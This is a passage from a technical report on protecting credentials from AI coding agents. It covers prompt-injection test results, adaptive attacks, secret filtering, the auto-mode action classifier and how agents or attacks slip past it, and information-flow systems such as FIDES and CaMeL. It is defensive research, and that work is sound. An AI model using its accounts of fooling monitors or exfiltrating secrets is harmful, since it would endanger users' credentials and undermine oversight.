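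When all 720 attempts on a model failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, if the attempts were independent. They weren't quite independent, because each scenario ran ten times. Counting scenarios instead raises the limit to about 4 per cent. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models compared. This put none of the compared models at a disadvantage, but a real attacker can refine an attack against the model the victim uses. The evaluation dates from July 2026 and used a browser connection built for the test, without either company's own browser safeguards. OpenAI had updated its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the figures, and both companies have released newer models since.

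An independent trial is consistent with Anthropic's figures. In June 2026, Willison reported on a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his email agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that the training works, but noted that a more sophisticated attacker might still have succeeded.

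Attackers who adapt have done much better in the past. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injection and related attacks. According to Willison, attackers' success rates against most of these defences were originally reported as near zero. The researchers got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time by adjusting their attacks to each defence, and human testers in a competition defeated all 12. These were older defences, so the percentages don't carry over to current models, but it is still true that testing with a fixed set of attacks shows only how a defence copes with that set.

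Even a low success rate can add up over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of working, a hundred attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can file another bug report on a public project with almost no effort, which puts them in a much stronger position than someone with one chance to fool one careful user.

Prompt injection is also only one way to misuse an agent. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all 720 injection attempts by Trajectory Labs, yet it submitted details to a fifth of the deceptive pages in the directed part of CredLeakBench. Those pages contained no planted commands for it to resist, although auto mode, which was off, might have blocked some of the submissions. The phishing exercise was similar, because the agent did what its user had typed. In late August 2026, Willison wrote about an attack on Claude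 Code in auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger said worked 80 per cent of the time. A reader objected that this wasn't prompt injection, because the model had followed no planted instructions, and Willison agreed. A benchmark of planted instructions would have missed this attack, which would still have harmed the user.

The objection is right about the trend. A single planted instruction is now unlikely to work on an agent running a recent, well-trained model, and a user with little worth stealing may reasonably accept that risk. The objection is weaker for an agent that holds production credentials and reads text that anyone can write. Adversa's test shows that a lot can also depend on which model is running.

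Willison applies a stricter standard, arguing that 99 per cent is a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. He says the only reliable protection is to remove one part of the trifecta, and he considers the agent's means of sending data out usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took that approach with Lockdown Mode, which it released for ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, but doesn't try to keep planted instructions out of what the model reads. OpenAI's head of security said the mode wasn't meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful, and recommended it to people at higher risk.

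## Filtering secrets before they enter the context

An agent can't repeat a password that never entered its context window, whether through carelessness or by following a stranger's instructions. Input filters are meant to keep secrets out while still letting the agent read what it needs. They range from rules that block whole files to software that masks anything in a tool result that looks like a credential.

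### Ignore files and deny rules

The simplest filter blocks files by name. The user lists files that the agent may not open, such as `.env`, and the harness doesn't read them. This takes almost no compute, and the harness doesn't have to detect secrets in the files' contents.

Products differ in how they treat a listed file. Docker's agent leaves it out of folder listings and search results and refuses to read or write it, according to Docker. Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, instead asks for explicit approval before viewing or editing the file, according to JetBrains' *aiignore*. The protection then depends on the user's answer.

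The rules also differ in which tools they apply to. Cursor, another coding tool, ignores `.env` files by default, but Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still read them. Claude Code's deny rules do cover common file commands in the terminal, and they follow links to their target files. But Anthropic describes the rules' coverage of the agent's built-in tools as a "best-effort attempt", and the rules don't apply to a command that searches a whole folder without naming the files in it.

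Some users may have written ignore rules that do nothing. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a post by the login software company Auth0, recommends ignore files as a partial measure and names `.claudeignore` as the one for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's current manual, this file "has no effect", and users should move its entries into deny rules. A developer who followed the post might not notice the problem until the agent opened one of the listed files.

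As the post says, an ignore file can't stop a key that is already in the prompt. It describes a developer whose tool for sending phone notifications required a key as an argument, so the developer wrote the key into the agent's standing instructions for the model to fill in. Secrets can also enter the prompt in ways other than instruction files.

A path rule protects a file, but the same value may be in several places. The password from the nightly job is probably in both a settings file and the log, so blocking only the settings file would still let the agent read the password in the log. Blocking the log too would keep the password out of the context, but then the agent couldn't find out why the job failed.

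Path rules also hide everything else in the file, including harmless settings that the agent may need. Claude Code lets users add exceptions to these rules. For example, a user can block every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`, so the agent can still learn the names of the settings from a template.

### Scrubbing the environment

Environment scrubbing removes credentials from the environment variables that the harness passes to the programs it starts, so a command that lists its variables can't print them.

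Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) describes how Codex prepares the variables for each command:

1. Codex starts with all the variables, with a minimal set such as the user's name and home folder, or with none.
2. Depending on a setting, it drops every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.
3. It drops any others that the user has excluded.
4. If the user has written a list of permitted variables, it keeps only those.
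5. It adds any values that the user has set specifically for the agent's commands.

A variable's name doesn't reliably show whether it holds a secret. A filter that looks for the three words would miss `DATABASE_URL`, a common name for a database address that may include a password, and would block `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, a harmless setting in a machine learning library. A list of permitted variables avoids the first mistake, but somebody has to work out which variables each program needs.

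Claude Code has a setting that removes credentials from the environment of shell commands and several other programs it starts. According to Anthropic, it recognises credentials by the variable's name or value, but leaves GitHub tokens and proxy settings in place. This is presumably because many ordinary commands would fail without them. A GitHub token can therefore still enter the context if the agent lists its environment variables.

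A scrub has to cover every tool that can read the secret, because one uncovered tool is enough to expose it to the agent. Microsoft reported a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action where the scrub covered only some of these tools. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that "a control that covers one path does not automatically cover the other."

Claude Code's sandbox can leave the same gap. Users can list credential files and variables in its settings, and sandboxed commands then can't open those files or receive those variables. But according to Anthropic, the sandbox applies only to shell commands, so the agent's file-reading tool can still open a listed file. A deny rule blocks that tool, and the harness also uses deny rules when it configures the sandbox. Blocking both routes therefore requires a deny rule and the sandbox, which is off by default.

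Scrubbing secrets from the environment also breaks commands that need them. A test that logs in to a service fails without its key, and a user in a hurry may restore the whole environment to get the test running. Anthropic advises users not to put API keys in environment variables in its cloud sessions, because any command the agent runs can read them and the service has no separate store for secrets.

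### Masking known values

Redaction removes secrets from a file or log before the agent reads it. This is easiest when the filter has a list of the secret values, because it can search for each one and replace it with asterisks.

GitHub Actions masks a project's registered secrets this way. According to GitHub's *About secrets*, the service also masks some unregistered sensitive values, and projects should mask any others themselves. The machine running the job does the masking, so it can hide a secret only if that job used the secret.

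GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that "automatic redaction is not guaranteed" because software can transform a secret in many ways. The filter relies largely on exact matches. If a project stores several passwords together as one block of structured data, the filter looks for the whole block and may miss a line that contains only one password. GitHub therefore advises projects to register each password separately.

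A program can also derive one credential from another, for instance by using a private key to create a signed login token. The token is a new value, so the filter won't catch it unless the project registers it too. The filter can miss encoded copies for the same reason. According to an older version of GitHub's guide, the masking also looked for common encodings such as Base64, but according to the later version, projects should register encoded values themselves.

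GitHub also notes that it isn't always obvious what a tool will print when it fails, and that secrets may end up in error logs. It recommends testing a workflow with both valid and invalid inputs and then reading the logs by hand. If a secret appears in them, the maintainers should delete the log and replace the secret.

Exact matching seldom removes the wrong text, but it can when the secret is an ordinary word. If the database password were `orders`, the filter would blank out that word throughout the log, including in table names. A reader might then guess the password from the text around the gaps.

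The filter also has to run before a tool's output reaches the agent. Dotenvx's *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code* describes software that gives the agent the real variables and masks any matching values that Claude prints. This keeps them off the screen, but if the agent has already displayed a variable through a tool call, the value may be in its context. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, instead has the log tool remove tokens and keys before it returns a result, so neither the harness nor the model provider receives them.

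### Recognising secrets nobody has listed

A list of secrets to filter won't include a key that a programmer forgot in an old commit, or a password that another team's software printed to a log. Kenney and colleagues want to keep credentials away from the model altogether, but they still name redaction among the places where risk remains. A company can move the credentials it knows about out of the model's reach, but a log may contain others.

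A filter has to recognize a secret that isn't on its list by how it looks. Many services' keys start with fixed characters, such as `AKIA` for some AWS keys and `ghp_` for some GitHub tokens, so pattern matching can find them quickly. Passwords have no such format, and new kinds of keys need new patterns.

*NovaFabric* (2026) records agents' runs and scans the recorded files with rules from gitleaks, a widely used secret scanner, before storing them. It then scans the redacted files again for anything left over, but this second scan can't catch kinds of secrets that the rules don't describe. Its documented blind spots include private keys in a standard text format, bearer tokens, passwords, database connection strings and several cloud companies' keys. These are not rare exceptions, since database passwords were the most common secret that Apiiro found in Claude Code's settings files.

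Looser patterns catch more secrets but also a lot of harmless text. Chen and colleagues flagged agent skills with a first-pass keyword search, and only 6 per cent of those skills turned out to leak credentials. The search also matched sample values such as `your-api-key-here` and instructions telling users they would need an API key. A filter that masked every match would hide documentation the agent needs.

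Scanners can also look for strings that seem random, as most generated keys do. They often measure this with Shannon entropy, which is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the distinct characters in a string, where *p* is the fraction of the string each character makes up. Entropy is measured in bits per character, and a higher value means the mix of characters is less predictable.

| Text | Entropy in bits per character |
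|---|---|
| `connection dropped` | 3.2 |
| `not-a-real-password` | 3.4 |
| A Git commit identifier (40 random-looking digits and letters from a to f) | Usually about 3.7 |
| Any string of eight characters | At most 3 |

An entropy filter with a threshold low enough to catch the sample password from the nightly job would also mask nearly every commit identifier, which an agent needs when it looks through a project's history. An eight-character password can't score above 3, however random it is, because it has at most eight different characters. Scanners therefore tend to combine entropy with other clues, such as a nearby variable name.

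A language model can use the context to recognise a secret that follows no pattern. *SlotGuard* tested this on 30 file names, some of which were sensitive because of what they revealed, such as a planned layoff. Rules alone found 40 per cent of the sensitive names and flagged nothing by mistake. With a small model running on the user's machine, the filter found all the sensitive names, but its combined accuracy score implies that about one in six names it flagged was harmless.

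The test was small and didn't involve passwords, so it is only weak evidence about credentials. The model also took about three-quarters of a second per check, compared with 14 microseconds for the rules to process a typical step of an agent's work. Over forty tool results, that adds about half a minute. In SlotGuard, the model is optional and can only suggest text to hide. The software then checks each suggestion against the original text.

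### What a 95 per cent filter lets through

Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of secrets, and an agent makes 20 reads during a long task, each containing one secret. If the misses are independent, the chance that the filter misses at least one secret is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, and one miss is enough to put a working password in the context.

In practice, a filter that fails to recognise a value will usually fail again when the value appears in the same form, so misses aren't independent. If the agent reads the same line of the same log 20 times, the filter will mask the password every time or not at all. The chance of a miss is then only 5 per cent, but a miss lets the password through on all 20 reads.

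The average can also hide a filter's failure on a whole category of secrets. A filter that catches every API key but misses every database password might still score 95 per cent on a test. It would work very well for a company whose logs contain only API keys, but it would be useless for the nightly job.

SlotGuard's developers tested a filter that replaced recognised secrets with labels by planting 852 fake credentials in 200 sessions. The filter missed the 200 credentials (23.5 per cent) that appeared in pieces instead of as a single string, and caught all the others. Each session contained one of these split credentials, so every session leaked. If the filter had missed credentials independently at the same rate, only about two-thirds of the sessions would have leaked.

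The full version of SlotGuard, which also links related pieces of text across a session, let none of the 852 through. But its developers also designed the test, and they didn't compare SlotGuard with the secret scanners that companies already use. They acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to detect every sensitive value.

Adding a second scanner helps if it misses different secrets from the first. In Apiiro's trial of two scanners on Claude Code's settings files, 215 files got past both, compared with about 238 expected if their misses had been unrelated. That is fairly encouraging, but the 215 are still 19 per cent of the files.

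### Placeholders

The harness can replace a password with a placeholder, which the agent can use in tool calls, unlike a row of asterisks. The harness keeps a table that matches each placeholder to its real value and gives the model only the placeholder. When the model requests a tool call that contains the placeholder, the harness substitutes the real value and runs the call. The agent could test the connection to the order database this way without the password entering its context.

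Docker's sandboxes for agents use placeholders for credentials. According to Docker's *Credentials*, an environment variable in the sandbox holds a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, and a separate program, the proxy, adds the real credential to requests for a particular website. Some programs check a key's format when they start, so users can choose a placeholder that passes the check.

A placeholder's form also affects how the model performs. *SlotGuard* reports a test in which four models attempted 200 invented office and programming tasks with different kinds of redaction. "Generic labels" replaced each sensitive value with a word such as `API_KEY`. "Typed placeholders" added a code so that the model could tell values apart. SlotGuard's own method replaced credentials with fakes in the same format and shortened file paths while keeping useful parts such as the file type.

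| Model | No redaction | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Each model completed only five of the 200 tasks when the redaction used generic labels. The redaction also hid file paths, and an agent can't open a file whose path it doesn't have, so this result doesn't mean that masking passwords makes an agent useless. A smaller test suggests that the form of the credentials also matters. SlotGuard completed 10 of 12 tasks, but only 6 when its developers turned off the realistic fake credentials. The difference is only four tasks, and all the tests used artificial material and models that are now somewhat old.

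Realistic fakes reveal a little information, such as which service a key belongs to and perhaps how long it is. This usually does little harm, because an outsider can't log in knowing only a key's format.

A placeholder stops the agent from copying a secret but not from using it, which is a more serious limit. If the agent requests an action that its user wouldn't approve, the harness may supply the real password just as it would for a legitimate request. SlotGuard's developers say their tool can't stop exfiltration caused by prompt injection. Docker reduces the risk by tying each credential to one website, as a credential broker does.

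### When the task depends on the hidden value

Masking the password in the nightly job would not have affected the diagnosis. Masking would have mattered more if the database had rejected the login because the job was still using last month's password. If the filter replaces both the old password and the new one with the same asterisks, the agent can't tell them apart.

Redaction can also lead an agent to try to repair a setting that was correct. *SlotGuard* notes that a model that finds `API_KEY` where a value should be may conclude that the credential is missing. If the agent rewrites the settings file from the redacted text, it could replace the working key with the label.

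A filter can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent facts about a value without showing it. SlotGuard replaces a secret with the same stand-in throughout a session, so the agent can tell whether the job and the database settings contain the same password. A filter could also report when a token expires. But a stand-in won't reveal a wrong character in the middle of a key, because the software made up those characters. The employee could check for that by comparing the two values and telling the agent only whether they match.

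## Letting the agent read and checking what it sends

Input filters have to recognise a secret before the agent reads it, and they interfere with tasks that need the hidden value. A harness could instead let the agent read anything and check what it sends. This is the strongest objection to the claim that reads aren't safe. If the harness reliably checked everything the agent sent, the employee's agent could read the whole log without leaking the password to the library's website, though the provider and the transcript would still have copies.

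A reviewer can check each action just before it runs, as auto mode's classifier does in Claude Code. Or the harness can track where data came from and refuse to send it anywhere less protected, which security researchers call information-flow control.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results. Anthropic also removes the agent's prose, because the agent might otherwise get an action past the check by writing, for example, that the user had implicitly approved it.

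Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to post `.env` to a web address. An agent that follows the instruction will request the post, but the classifier never reads the file, so the instruction can't influence it. The classifier doesn't need the file to identify the problem, because the user never asked to send the project's settings to an outside address. A successful injection has to fool the agent and also produce a request that looks reasonable given what the user wanted.

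Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. It did worse on real cases of overeager behavior when it also received the prose and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The drawback, as Anthropic acknowledges, is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job using a job number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

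The same is true of secrets, so in the nightly job the classifier has to judge the draft without seeing what the agent read. If the draft quotes the line from the log, the classifier may well recognise a database address with a password in the usual place. A password that looks like an ordinary word is harder to spot in a sentence, because the classifier hasn't read the line that shows what the word is for. If the agent attaches the log instead of quoting it, the tool call may contain only the file's name.

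A harness could close part of this gap by passing the classifier a yes-or-no flag that the harness sets itself, such as whether the session has opened a file containing a key. This wouldn't let hostile text in, because an attacker can't write instructions into the flag. Anthropic has already done something similar with other facts, such as the state of the project's version control.

### How much the classifier misses

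The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The first pass wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the second pass cut that to 0.4 per cent. But the second pass also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The share of misses rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real overeager actions, and from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts.

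Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The same mistake could easily happen in the nightly job, because the employee did ask for a bug report and the classifier has to work out that the request didn't cover the password. The kinds of exfiltration that Anthropic lists in its synthetic test, such as pushing code to an untrusted repository, don't include a post that the user wants but that contains a secret by accident.

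In Anthropic's August experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have stopped only six more. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

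Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On the unseen attacks, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

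| Test | Missed by the classifier |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions, March | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, March | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands also shown to testers, August | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, before the changes | 12% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 7% |

The tests use different actions, so the rows don't show a trend. Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic says the attacks are more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

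Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the sessions.

The classifier is a better reviewer than a person clicking through prompts, but it may not be good enough to justify unchecked reads, because a blocked agent can try again. Auto mode limits these retries. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask. Anthropic's manual warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

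### Rules about secrets and destinations

Anthropic has since given the classifier explicit rules on what may go where, which treat secrets differently from merely confidential information. A company's unpublished code may go to the company's private repository, for example, but Anthropic says that making a repository private "never clears secrets" into it. This is sensible, because everyone with access to the repository could use a password stored there, and the password would stay in the project's history.

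By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the repository's configured addresses, and treats everything else as external until the user lists it. It also checks what a push contains, and blocks the push if it would add a secret to a commit or make an automated build send secrets elsewhere.

A user can override most of the rules by asking for the exact action, but the rule against exfiltration is a "hard deny" that no request in the conversation can override. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

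The review still has gaps. Users who replace the list of hard denies without including the defaults lose the built-in exfiltration rule. A command already approved by a narrow permission rule normally runs without review. The classifier can also lack information about a destination. It treats a repository as private unless its input indicates otherwise. If the agent runs a command to check, the classifier doesn't receive the result, because Claude Code leaves tool results out of its requests to the classifier. The user can solve this by writing in a message that the repository is public.

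With these rules, the classifier compares how sensitive the data is with how open the destination is. It still has to infer the sensitivity from the text of the request.

### The rule against writing down

Information-flow control makes the same comparison, but reads the sensitivity from a label that travels with the data. The idea comes from military computing, where in the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model of a system that holds documents at several levels of secrecy. One of its rules forbids users to read above their level. Another forbids a program handling secret data to write to a less protected place, even if its user has permission to write there. This rule blocks the write even if the program contains hidden instructions to copy the data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents, whose sensitive data shouldn't flow to destinations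 that aren't authorized to receive it.

In symbols, let ℓ(x) be the label of a piece of data x. Write a ⊑ b when label b is at least as restrictive as label a. The join, a ⊔ b, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If an agent's context window contains x₁ to xₙ, then

ℓ(context) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

A sink is any place the agent's output can go, such as a file, a web page or a message. The agent may send something to a sink s only if

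ℓ(context) ⊑ clearance(s)

Suppose there are two labels, with public ⊑ secret. The join of anything with "secret" is then "secret". If the company labels its server logs as secret, the nightly job goes like this:

| Step | Context's label | Sink's clearance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee asks why the job failed | Public | | |
| The agent reads the log | Secret | | |
| The agent explains the failure to the employee | Secret | Secret | Allowed |
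| The agent tries to post the bug report | Secret | Public | Blocked |

The harness labelled the log based on its source, so nobody had to recognise the password. The rule would block the post whether the agent quoted the line, reworded it or attached the file. But somebody has to assign the labels correctly. If the company had labelled its logs as public, the rule would have let the agent post the password.

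A label can also be the set of people who may read something, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Costa, Köpf and colleagues. The join of two such labels keeps only the people in both sets. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. With these labels, the agent could send the log to a colleague who looks after the server, but not to a website that anyone can open.

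In the Microsoft model, a file the agent writes takes on the label of the data that went into it. A test script containing the password would still be labeled secret when another agent opened it a month later. An ordinary Git repository doesn't keep these labels, so a company would have to build the tracking itself.

### Over-labelling

A context's label can rise but never fall, so once the agent has read the log, the rule blocks everything it tries to publish for the rest of the session. Researchers call this label creep. The rule blocks the bug report even if the agent has masked the password, and it would also block a spelling correction on the library's website.

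This is less of a problem in ordinary programs, because they can label each variable separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model's context combines text from many sources. The safe assumption is therefore that each output drew on all of that text.

One remedy is to keep the secret in a separate context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested this by simulating teams of agents, without running any model. They measured the share of a task's tool calls that handled secret data or ran in a context that already had the secret label. Concentrating the sensitive calls in a few agents reduced this share in every arrangement they tried. Using more agents also helped, but it added connections to watch. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents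 have 190. Even the ideal arrangement left some calls with the secret label, and they conclude that such systems also need a way to release data.

In the nightly job example, the employee could have a subagent read the log and explain the failure, but the explanation comes from the log, so it is secret too. Before any of it can appear in a public bug report, someone or something has to lower its label, a step called declassification.

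Costa and colleagues reduce the risk by limiting how much information an answer can contain. The agent could ask an isolated model whether the connection had dropped without a retry, and accept only yes or no. A single yes can't contain a password, so a policy could allow the agent to use it in a public report. The report would lack the exact error message but would still describe the fault. The policy should also limit the number of questions, because about 48 yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal a random password of eight letters and digits.

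Software can also estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the others. In tests on an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way and made errors in 3.9 per cent of episodes. This is useful, but it replaces a firm rule with an estimate that will sometimes be wrong.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built these ideas into a system called FIDES. Besides confidentiality, its labels record whether data is trusted, so that text from outsiders can't steer important actions. It handles each tool result in a fixed way:

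1. The harness labels the result.
2. If the label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model with no tools answer a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the label.
4. The model can also open the variable and read it, but the context then takes on its label.
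5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the policy for that tool.

A variable resembles the placeholders that some filters substitute for passwords, but FIDES doesn't need to find the sensitive part of a result, because it hides everything that has the more restrictive label.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work, banking and travel booking while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but the researchers inspected them by hand and concluded that none had succeeded.

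The security reduced the number of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The simple average across the four areas falls from 84 per cent without checks to 42 per cent with them, and FIDES raises it to 50 per cent. The policy causes many of these failures by design. For example, it forbids the agent from following instructions in a file it reads, which several banking tasks required. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 per cent with the other model. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks to the checks.

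These results mainly concern injection and are weaker evidence about an agent that leaks a password by accident. In the tests, FIDES hid untrusted results but not results that were merely confidential. Its policies can also let a secret through. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that allows the agent to send data if every recipient may read it, or if the agent decided to send it while its context contained only trusted text. The policy assumes that an agent nobody has manipulated is doing what its user wants.

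That assumption fails in the nightly job. If the log contains no text from outsiders, the policy treats the context as trusted and would allow the bug report with the password in it. The employee meant to send the report but not the password. Costa and colleagues note that a company can require both conditions, which gives a much stronger guarantee. However, requiring both would also block the bug report when the agent had masked the password.

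### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 at Google DeepMind, settles the plan before the agent reads anything. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model turns the user's request into a short program and never receives the tool results. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call.

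Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. Someone who plants instructions in the channel can't add a step to the program, because it was written before the agent read the channel. They might still trick the second model into returning a different address, so the policy also checks where the address came from.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put that share at 67 per cent. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, write that systems of this kind can lower task completion by up to 30 per cent. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it counts only the tasks a protected agent finishes without help, while many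 real agents without such protection would have to ask a person to approve each important action.

CaMeL's design suits tasks with predictable steps. Debugging is less predictable because an agent reads a log to find out which file to open next. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the agent open a variable and accept the restrictions that follow. Costa and colleagues found that at most a tenth of AgentDojo's workspace and travel tasks require the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads, but more than 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks do. AgentDojo has no coding section, so these results are weak evidence of how either system would work in a coding agent.

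Neither system stops every leak. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL alone doesn't prevent an observer from learning something from how long an action takes, how many times it repeats or what errors it causes. FIDES has a similar gap, because the order of an agent's tool calls can reveal something about the data that influenced them. These signals usually reveal far less than a bug report containing the whole password.

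### Successors in 2026

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that keep results between requests. SPA saves each result with its label and shows the model only a description of the result when the model plans a later task. If the employee put off the bug report for a week, the log would still be labelled secret when the agent came back to it. On AgentDojo, SPA reduced successful attacks to zero, and to 0.2 per cent on a version with several linked requests. But turning on its flow checks cut completed tasks from 53 to 29 per cent on the original benchmark, mostly because the checks rejected plans in which outside data fed into an important action.

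CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking its whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. When a plan fails, CaMeLoT sends the planning model the reason and lets it try again. SPA deliberately gives no such feedback, so that a model can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. A repaired plan still satisfies the written policy, so this difference matters most where the policy has gaps.

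Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, which extends FIDES by telling the agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action. With o4-mini, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES overall but required about half as many approvals.

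A Prudentia user can declare a piece of untrusted data safe, and the agent can then act on it freely. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify private data this way, because whether it should be released depends on where it is going. Instead, Prudentia prompts the user about each send. In the nightly job, it could show the employee the draft and its source, a company log. The employee would be more likely to read this prompt carefully than the fiftieth routine request of the day, but would still have to notice the password.

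## Keeping credentials where the agent cannot read them

A check on what the agent sends has to catch every credential, every time. A company can rely less on that check by keeping its credentials in a credential broker, a separate program that logs in to services on the agent's behalf, so the agent can use a service without holding the credential for it. Docker's proxy, which swaps a placeholder for the real credential, is a simple example.

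### A brokered request

To post the bug report in the nightly job example, the agent needs access to an account on the library's website, which expects a token with each request. With a broker, the post goes like this:

1. Before the session, an administrator stores the token in the broker, ties it to the website's address and names the connection `library-bugs`.
2. The agent drafts the report and requests a tool call that contains the connection's name and the text to post.
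3. The broker checks that this agent may use `library-bugs` and that the request is going to the approved address.
4. The broker adds the token to a header of the request and sends it.
5. The website replies with a link to the new report, and the harness appends the reply to the prompt.

The context window now holds the connection's name, the draft and the reply, but not the token, which travelled only between the broker and the website. If someone later tricks the agent into trying to reveal the token, the agent won't have it.

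The database password from the log is still in the context, though, and the draft may quote it. A broker protects only the credentials stored in it, and the nightly job kept its own password. If the job had logged in to the database through a broker, it would have had no password to print in the log.

### Proxies, temporary tokens and lent keys

Brokers don't all work this way. Hartman (2026) compares three models in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*. It is one person's proposal to the body that sets internet standards, not an adopted standard, and it expires on 30 September 2026.

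| Model | What the agent receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Only the service's reply | Every request takes an extra hop, and nothing works if the proxy fails |
| Temporary token | A token that works for seconds or minutes | The service has to support such tokens |
| Lent key | The real key, which the broker cancels after the task | If the cancellation fails, the key keeps working |

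Hartman recommends temporary tokens wherever a service supports them, partly because they let the agent contact the service directly. But the proxy is safer for keeping secrets out of a context window, because a temporary token is still a real credential. If the harness passes the token through the model, it spreads to the same places as any other text. Hartman's design makes stolen copies less useful by binding each token to a cryptographic key, which the agent's software uses to sign every request. A thief with only the token can't use it, but a misled agent can still sign its own requests.

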